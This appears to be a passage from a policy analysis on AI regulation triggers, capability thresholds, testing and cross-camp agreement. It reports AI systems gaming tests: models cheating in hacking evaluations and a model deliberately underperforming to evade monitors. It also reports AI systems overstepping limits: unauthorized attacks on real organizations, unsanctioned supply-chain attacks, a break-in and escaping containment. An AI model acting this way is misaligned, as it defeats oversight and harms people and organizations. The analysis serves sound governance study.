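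A trigger for self-improvement is harder to design. OpenAI's 2025 framework said a model would reach the Critical level if it produced either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Three months at that pace would equal fifteen months of 2024 progress. The first sign could come earlier, but it may be a false alarm because, as IFP points out, full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. People who doubt that superintelligence is achievable will prefer the second sign, which measures actual acceleration, while people who believe it is achievable will worry that this sign comes too late.

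### What to measure

Tests of ability are expensive and require a finished or nearly finished model, so laws often use a proxy.

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it before training begins | A fixed limit covers less and less as methods improve |
| Revenue | Accountants already check it, and it spares small firms | It has little to do with what a model can do |
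| Tested ability | It concerns the danger itself | Tests can miss abilities, and new models quickly outgrow them |
| Perplexity | It gives one cheap number for any language model | It leaves out skills that matter and companies can manipulate it |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply above 10<sup>26</sup>. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, an ability that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when a law took effect needs, after $t$ years,

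$$\frac{10^{26}}{g^{t}}.$$

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Halving every eight months makes $g$ about 2.8, and every fourteen months makes it 1.8. Their data end in 2023, and AI may have sped up the research since then. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic, and the gain applies fully to training efficiency, $g$ is now about 2.8<sup>1.7</sup>, or 5.8.

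| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.2 years |
| 5.8 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 years |

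California's law took effect in January 2026. On the central estimate, an ability that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations then will need only a tenth as many by the spring of 2028. A developer could then legally build it while staying well below the state's limit, and no official would receive a warning.

Legislators could lower the compute limit every year to keep covering models that reach a fixed level of danger, but the law would then also cover many weaker models whose developers used less efficient methods. To cover only the most advanced companies, they would have to raise the limit, because those companies keep using more compute. It would be better to use compute to decide who has to run tests, and use the results to decide who has further duties. The EU code works roughly this way.

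A revenue threshold spares small companies from paperwork, but it can miss a startup that has little income and builds a dangerous model. It can also miss a company that uses its best model only for its own research, because that model earns nothing directly. On the transformative view, that may be the most important model.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the $i$-th word of a text (or fragment of a word) the probability $p_i$, based on everything before it, the perplexity over $N$ words is

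$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain on average as if choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, and language models have generally become more capable as their perplexity fell. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests and that it had published how its own scores changed over time. The company did not specify a threshold.

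Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies could then keep making a model more capable without crossing the limit.

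Another drawback of perplexity as a basis for compromise is that it doesn't show whether a model has improved at hacking or at writing poetry. A limit on perplexity makes sense if general intelligence is itself the danger, which skeptics deny. They have much more reason to accept a threshold tied to a particular harm.

### False alarms and missed abilities

How much a positive test result proves depends partly on how likely the ability was beforehand. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that a new model has the ability, the probability after a positive result is

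$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Someone who started at 50% should now be 90% sure, while someone who started at 1% should be only 8% sure and can reasonably want more evidence before accepting a burdensome duty. A second positive result from an independent test raises the skeptic's estimate to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. Several tests by different organizations can therefore lead people to agree even if they would disagree about any one test.

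Real tests give false alarms when models score well without having the ability being tested. A model may have seen the answers in training, which was OpenAI's worry about the public benchmark, or it may cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read what a model did as well as count its successes.

Missed abilities are probably the bigger problem. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts. Ten test runs have a 60% chance of showing no successes, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 99% chance of at least one. A hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the British range. Testers also usually limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and the UK institute found that raising these limits changes the measured ability. An attacker with more money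 than the testers may therefore get more capability from the model than they measured.

A company can also decide not to monitor a model based on a guess about what it can do. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

Finally, a model that recognizes a test could perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The model did this under instruction, and OpenAI found it more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions in general. But the result weakens any rule under which a low score is enough to avoid a duty. Regulators can reduce the problem by also letting real incidents trigger the duty, since a model that has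 broken into a company's systems has shown the ability regardless of its score.

Testing has risks of its own. During one routine hacking evaluation, the UK institute's AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A rule that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should also require secure places to run those tests.

### Companies judging their own models

At OpenAI, the internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, so the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also lose revenue if it has. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders had no good way to check who was doing the assessments in the month it was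 deciding about Astra.

The Critical rating is evidence against the most cynical view of self-assessment, since OpenAI gave its own model the rating most burdensome to itself. Self-assessment is more worrying when the company judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Before the release, OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

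Twenty-five days after the release, on September 28, the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other organizations then install. AISI found that Astra did this without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both findings can be true, because the two organizations tested different situations. But the company decided to release the model based on tests it had chosen, and the less favorable result came afterwards.

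The company also controls the framework's text. OpenAI said it rewrote the framework in August because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building, which is plausible. But a company isn't tightly bound by a rule it can rewrite in the same month the rule starts to constrain it. The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November are a partial remedy, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for them to disclose conflicts of interest. An outside assessment would be part of the trigger only if the company or a law made release depend on it.

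### Triggers without a shared response

Even if a company's tests are accurate and it applies its threshold honestly, other organizations still have to respond. Mengesha argues that current safety policies specify when each company should act but leave governments, cloud providers, power companies and hospitals without a plan. In a crisis, they would either hold critical conversations for the first time or act without knowing how the others were making decisions.

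The export order on Claude Fable 5 is an example of the problem. Anthropic could bar foreign nationals only by shutting the model down for everyone, which a single planning exercise would probably have revealed. In the Astra case, Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses after the December results, three months after OpenAI began selling a Critical model.

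Uncertainty about other people's responses can also weaken prevention. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a climate disaster. When they don't know where the dangerous threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back and sees less point in paying. AI companies could face the same problem, since they disagree about where the danger begins and can't see what their competitors would do when they reached it.

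Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. One scenario might involve a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

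Filing a plan takes little effort, so Mengesha wants to add rewards and penalties. Good plans could make a company eligible for government contracts or public computing resources. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was met and it failed to act. The scenarios could be public and the responses restricted, because a detailed response plan would also help an attacker.

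Organizations with opposite forecasts can use the registry, since they can disclose what they would do in a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. A hospital that expects no AI catastrophe can still file a plan for losing its computers for a week. Companies may resist, as Mengesha acknowledges, because a written trigger limits their managers' freedom and reveals their trade-offs to competitors. The bond also requires somebody to decide whether the trigger fired, and a company with money at stake will dispute that.

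### The four questions applied to triggered rules

If the skeptics are right that superintelligence isn't achievable, rules triggered by AI's hacking or biological weapons capabilities still reduce ordinary crime and accidents. Complying with them will cost more than skeptics expected before 2026, because AI has already met one of the triggers. Rules triggered by runaway AI research should cost little beyond testing, provided the threshold measures how much AI speeds up research and doesn't count every task that AI takes over.

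If superintelligence is achievable, a triggered rule can require safeguards while a model is still inside the company, which liability and limits on public release can't do. OpenAI's framework did this with Astra. It is doubtful that this would be enough for a system that improves itself, since the slower of OpenAI's two signs appears only after months of rapid progress and the company decides when either has appeared.

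A false alarm causes weeks of delay and interrupts some work, but the developer can lift the restrictions after better tests. Failing to detect an ability is worse, because the low score reassures everybody. The most avoidable mistake is a fixed compute limit that legislators leave in place while training methods improve.

Triggered rules produce useful evidence even when no trigger fires. OpenAI's tests uncovered two previously unknown software flaws, which the company was reporting to the maintainers, and Zero Energy showed how quickly attacks were becoming cheaper. To keep getting such evidence, governments have to pay for new tests faster than models outgrow the old ones. In 2026, models outgrew the UK institute's hardest range the first time it was used.

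## What opposing camps agree on and where agreement ends

A policy that looks robust in a table of losses can still fail if people with opposite forecasts won't support it. The two groups whose essays define the debate have looked for policies they would both support, though neither had much reason to expect success. The AI Futures Project had called its biggest disagreement with the skeptics "paradigmatic", and in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their guide why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

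### The joint essay

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen (who co-wrote *AI 2027*) and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. Carlini drafted an essay from these and other conversations, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland rewrote it until it expressed views they all held. Asterisk published it that November.

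On policy, the authors agreed that:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside safety researchers need a legal safe harbor.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate models and track how AI spreads.
- Current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
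- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and shouldn't rely on alignment research as the only defense.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Some of these points of agreement hide a disagreement about later systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls such as monitoring will help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Although it considers AI more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, it is also more open to giving AI authority. It says that handing important decisions to AI might one day make sense, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe.

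The agreement on secrecy is stronger because, unlike in Mongin's bridge example, neither side's support depends on the other being wrong. The two camps disagree about how much automated research will speed up progress, but both want information about it to reach people outside the companies quickly, and that information would help show which camp is right.

The essay doesn't mention halts, licenses, liability or chip controls. It lists points of agreement, so the omissions don't prove that its authors debated these measures and gave up. But halts and licenses are among the measures where a wrong forecast would do the most damage, so agreement on them would have been surprising.

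### A shared forecast that failed

The paper also predicted that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. The second part proved wrong within a year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

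The forecast was far too cautious, even allowing that mathematics isn't an experimental science and that Alpöge guided Claude. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. AI's record outside mathematics is still mixed, since expert reviewers rejected the open-ended research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues.

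Both camps made this forecast, so its failure doesn't prove either of them right. But the *AI 2027* team had agreed to it "only barely", and events have moved closer to their view. The essay's prediction about jobs could still come true, as could its suggestion that an AI system might be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

The policy agreements mostly survive, because the measures were chosen to make sense in any future. Disclosure, audits and government expertise are more useful if AI improves faster than expected. Secret acceleration is also a more immediate worry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

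The agreement that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good" has held up less well. It now needs an exception for models with dangerous abilities, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because attackers as well as defenders could have used it. The rule against giving AI control of critical systems is based partly on AI's unreliability, so pressure to relax the rule will grow as AI becomes more reliable. The break-ins of 2026 are a good reason not to relax it yet.

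The bigger change is how long the agreement can last. It was strongest for the period before AI can do virtually everything top humans can do. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they think that period may be nearly over. They still support the essay's measures but no longer think those measures are enough.

### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

In August 2026 IFP published 23 recommendations on automated AI research, all meant to be worth adopting even if the danger proves small. It proposed five criteria for choosing such measures:

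1. They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They shouldn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

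The third criterion comes closest to testing robustness. The second and fifth protect people who expect AI to stay normal, and the fourth protects companies that want to be careful but fear losing to a competitor. The first makes sense as a limit on restrictions but can't apply to every measure on the list, because a new power line, for example, doesn't target any dangerous activity.

The table applies the third criterion to five of IFP's measures and adds what else a supporter has to believe.

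| Measure | If AI stays normal | If automated research takes off | What a supporter must also believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 million dollars a year for a federal center that tests AI | Helps officials deal with hacking and other misuse | Gives officials earlier warning | Very little |
| 80 million dollars a year for a pathogen early-warning system | Detects natural outbreaks | Also detects engineered ones | Very little |
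| Technology to verify how data centers use their chips | Has a few uses in audits and security | Makes a limited international agreement possible | Governments may someday want such an agreement |
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Costs sales, and may help the US in its rivalry with China | May buy time for safety work | The US would use the time well, and China's response wouldn't cancel the gain |
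| Easier permits for data centers and power lines | Makes AI cheaper and more available | Speeds up research as well as defense | More computing power in the US makes the world safer |

### Government capacity to test AI

The federal government already has an AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to fund a staff of 184 and let CAISI place people inside AI companies, pay outside evaluators and report directly to a senior official. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has recommended a similar budget, $50 million to $100 million a year.

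The center would cost 84 million dollars a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one billion-dollar accident every twelve years. This calculation doesn't assume superintelligence, and anyone who expects superintelligence would need the center to prevent much less to justify its cost.

Better testing can also prevent unnecessary restrictions. A well-staffed center could have compared Claude Fable 5 with weaker models before the June export order cut off users around the world.

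The proposal becomes more controversial when CAISI moves from measuring AI to judging its risks. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research. It doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to them, and says the main benefit would come from planning the response in advance. But someone would still have to choose the thresholds, and people who agree on a test result can disagree about how much danger it indicates.

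### Verification, chips and China

Verification technology would let one country check how another uses its AI chips without reading secret data. For example, a device could record a data center's power use, which inspectors could use to infer whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. They could also rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the operator declared. IFP notes that by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on these methods.

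IFP worries that without more precise enforcement technology, the only enforceable agreements would involve large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Opponents of halts therefore have a reason to fund this technology, and supporters of a long slowdown need it to enforce one. Their interests still partly conflict, because easier enforcement also makes a slowdown more likely. A skeptic has to decide whether a more precise tool is worth that risk. It probably is if a frightened government would otherwise use a cruder one.

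Seven of IFP's recommendations aim to extend the US lead over China. One of them, better security for model weights, is useful no matter who tries to steal them. Support for the chip proposals depends much more on people's views of China. IFP puts the lead at about eight months and estimates that stopping distillation could add another seven. Its best case is a lead of over two years, so tighter chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more months.

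A longer American lead over China reduces the danger only if American companies use it to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the US should keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China. He also says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down because China is two years behind could still lose its customers to an American rival, unless a domestic rule binds them both.

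The controls' effect on diplomacy is also uncertain. IFP expects a bigger lead to give the US more leverage in negotiations. China might see the controls as an attack on its economy and refuse to admit American inspectors. People can hold either view regardless of what they think about superintelligence, so showing that a policy works under both forecasts doesn't settle this question.

The recommendation on data centers divides people for another reason. IFP reports that fourteen states were considering moratoria and that New York had paused permits for the largest new sites. IFP would instead let communities opt in to special industrial zones in return for guaranteed benefits, such as school funding. Developers would have to supply enough new power and pay for grid upgrades. The plan suits people who want AI to spread, but anyone who wants to slow AI by limiting computing power would have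 to oppose it.

### Measures that one side must reject

The measures the joint essay left out are harder to agree on because they would do a lot of harm if one of the forecasts is right.

| Measure | Who has good reason to reject it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halting frontier development | People who expect AI to stay normal | They lose the benefits of AI and gain almost no protection |
| Requiring a license to build advanced models | The same people | It limits competition in order to keep AI scarce |
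| Letting officials block a model | Many of the same people | Officials would have to act on a disputed estimate of catastrophe |
| Banning new data centers | The same people, and some who expect superintelligence | A ban stops useful AI along with dangerous research |
| Overriding state AI laws without an equally strict federal law | People who fear catastrophe, and people who worry about ordinary harm | It removes protection that already exists |

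Licensing restricts in advance who may build a model, so it is a form of nonproliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider brittle. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they also oppose safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The review adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Skeptics like them could oppose a federal law that overrode state rules on deepfakes, even if it also overrode rules on catastrophes they don't expect. The dispute over state law therefore doesn't divide people neatly by their forecasts for AI.

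People who disagree about much else support giving the government power to block models. Amodei wants it to be able to stop the commercial release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that avoids arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees "many huge problems" with this but prefers it to trusting the companies. The Fable 5 order complicates the skeptics' position because it shows that the US government can already stop a model under export law. Skeptics might accept a published procedure as an improvement on the current situation while still opposing any wider power.

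Even people who think superintelligence is impossible have a reason to oppose a ban on it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Governments could not wait until a superintelligent system existed before enforcing the ban. They would have to stop ordinary training runs that might lead to one, and skeptics would lose the benefits of those models.

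*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that the treaty would give up the US lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. It argues that racing to superintelligence would be even more dangerous, but that argument will persuade only people who think such a race could succeed.

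### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatories by September, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It calls for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now, so it is much easier for a skeptic to accept than a halt.

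The signers want the government involved because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies might all prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face break-in that companies might have to pace development so that society has time to harden its defenses. Someone who doubts superintelligence could agree, since hospitals need time to repair their computers whether or not it arrives.

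IFP points out that the letter gives little evidence for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. Under IFP's definition, the government would set thresholds for dangerous research and encourage companies that crossed them to move staff and computing power into safety work or new uses of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Skeptics who want AI to spread would benefit from the work on new uses, and the policy would mainly slow research they don't expect to succeed.

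### Plan A

The AI Futures Project went much further than the letter. Its *AI 2040*, or Plan A, is a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote part of it, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records, then move the chips to licensed data centers that each country can inspect. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

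The governments then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts, and put large numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers. Moving too slowly is also risky, because treaties break down and better algorithms eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

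Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years to develop. That would be too late if Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is right, unless governments first pause using cruder methods. Verification research is therefore urgent for anyone who takes Plan A seriously.

Alexander concedes that if AI only produces some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and Plan A doesn't matter either way. An Astral Codex Ten reader objected that slowing those inventions would make the world worse for no reason. The reader has a point, although a ceiling would do little harm if AI never came close to it. The inspections and joint control of chips, however, would be expensive from the start under either forecast. Plan A therefore fails IFP's third criterion, even if it is the right policy for someone who expects superintelligence in 2030.

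### What Anthropic's delay achieves

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) The company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and said no incident had caused the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

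Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic can keep finding better methods through its other research during the delay.

The 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new frontier model. If it stayed in force through a period of rapid self-improvement, the project estimates that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which the project estimates would delay the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

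These estimates have wide ranges and come from a model that assumes a fast loop of self-improvement, so a skeptic has no reason to accept them. But a skeptic may find the waiting period easier to accept than a halt, because it restricts one use of a new model inside a few companies and still lets them sell it. If automated research never accelerates much, the wait slows it a little and the public loses little. Regulators would still need to define which models count as a significant advance, and inspectors would need enough access to check that a company was waiting.

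For people who want a real slowdown, Dario Amodei's proposal is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days each time, that would add only 84 days.

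People can agree on a forecast and still disagree on policy. Lifland and Amodei broadly agree that AI is improving dangerously fast. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China, while Amodei thinks companies can do this with the right choices.

### Is common ground too weak?

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may see the joint essay's measures as a distraction. One commenter on *AI 2040* puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the companies carry on as they are, and considers even Plan A inadequate because it lets research continue. On this view, a reporting law could do harm by making the public feel safe.

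The earlier loss table offers a rough test of whether to hold out for more. If superintelligence comes, the losses are 100 with no policy, 85 with incident reporting and 30 with a halt. Suppose a campaigner who refuses to compromise has a chance $h$ of winning a halt and otherwise gets nothing. The expected loss is then $100 - 70h$. Accepting a reporting law guarantees a loss of no more than 85, even if it destroys all hope of a halt. Refusing is better only if

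$$h > \frac{15}{70} \approx 21\%.$$

Multiplying all three losses by a thousand doesn't change this threshold, so a greater fear of extinction isn't enough to justify holding out. The threshold depends on how much the weaker measure helps. If reporting would lower the loss only from 100 to 99, the campaigner should hold out whenever the chance of a halt is above 1.4%.

People can accept a compromise and still campaign for more. In one post, Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and also calls for a pause in AI research. A halt would require technology to detect cheating and officials who understand AI, so some of the modest measures make a halt more feasible.

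### Does it lend weight to speculation?

Some skeptics have the opposite worry, that planning for superintelligence with people who expect it makes a speculative idea look established. According to Jotwell's review, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that even if the dangers eventually arrive, anything governments do now to prepare will prove misdirected.

Worries about superintelligence have become harder to dismiss as speculation. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago computer scientists named the signs that would make them worry, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects to people who respond by naming a new sign. But these events don't prove that superintelligence will follow, and people can still prepare for the wrong danger.

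Skeptics can support measures that don't depend on a particular scenario. A testing center can study whatever new ability appears, and better hospital security protects against both human and AI attackers. The objection that a policy depends on one scenario has more force against a detailed plan for how two governments should manage AI in 2035. It also applies to some of IFP's list, because verification technology would have limited uses if nobody ever needed an international agreement.

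### Does it open the way to heavier regulation?

A skeptic might accept a reporting law and then find that its supporters want a licensing system. This worry is reasonable, since Lifland openly describes Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Some preparations would also make later restrictions easier to enforce. For example, IFP wants the Commerce Department to keep a registry of AI chips, which would be very useful to a government planning a halt.

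So far, AI rules have often become weaker before they took effect. New York narrowed the RAISE Act and cut its fines, and companies have relaxed their own safety commitments. These examples are evidence against the idea that every small rule leads to a larger one, though the next law may not follow the same course.

IFP argues that refusing to prepare could lead to worse regulation. If automated research caused a serious accident, voters would demand action, and politicians without a plan might choose a crude measure such as a broad ban on data centers. IFP's fifth criterion is meant to reassure people who worry more about regulators than about such an accident. A testing center with no power to ban anything meets that criterion fairly easily. A chip registry is harder to defend, because officials could use the records that help them catch smugglers to identify data centers to shut down.

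## Revising rules as evidence arrives

Some skeptics fear that a limited AI rule will expand into a sweeping one, while people who expect superintelligence fear that it won't be strengthened in time. A legislature can partly address both concerns by specifying in the law what evidence would lead to tightening or loosening it. Policy researchers call this planned adaptation. Unlike in ordinary amendment, lawmakers choose the conditions for change before anyone knows which side the evidence will favor.

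In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that government agencies track what AI can do, set "if-then" triggers for stricter controls, and review incidents and near misses every three or six months. Xavier wants the plan to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but hasn't tested it. The triggers can only tighten controls, and a skeptic also needs to know what would loosen them.

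Amodei proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a new model for AI research. A fuller plan for it might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The pace of AI progress at each developer, estimated by two outside evaluators |
| Review | Every six months, and within 30 days if an estimate crosses a limit |
| Tightening | The wait rises from 14 days to 60 if both estimates reach twice the old pace |
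| Loosening | The wait ends if both estimates stay below 1.3 times the old pace for two years |
| Expiry | The rule lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it |

Current laws only partly provide for revising rules as evidence arrives. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But the legislature has to pass any change, and the law doesn't specify what evidence would justify one.

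### How the rules for genetic engineering loosened

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments and required one of four levels of physical containment for the rest.

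Much of the research used K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1977, specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

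NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in December 1978, exempting several classes of experiment and lowering the containment level for many others. In January 1980 it allowed most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli at the lowest level. It could move this quickly because the guidelines weren't a statute, which would probably have taken longer to relax. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

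The precedent should encourage skeptics, since officials dropped restrictions once the evidence went against them. But K-12 stayed the same from year to year, so a reassuring result continued to apply, whereas each new AI model needs its own tests. The biologists could also test the accident they feared on a few mice, but nobody can safely run such a test with an AI system that might escape human control.

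### A forecast that depends on what happens first

To revise a rule in this way, a government needs to know which observations would bring the forecasts closer together. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on this with 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

They asked how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. To meet that threshold, "effective compute" would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

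The participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had already done better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month.

| Group | Chance of a threefold speedup | If AI wins at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 18% |

The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. Success on a set of day-long research tasks wouldn't have had this effect, because many participants in both groups already expected it by 2027. A good indicator must therefore be something at least one side doesn't expect.

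The groups also estimated the chance of extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For all four events, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold speedup in AI progress, but the gap remained. The sample was tiny and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the figures are only suggestive. But they fit the published debate, in which the doubts of skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly about what happens after a capability exists.

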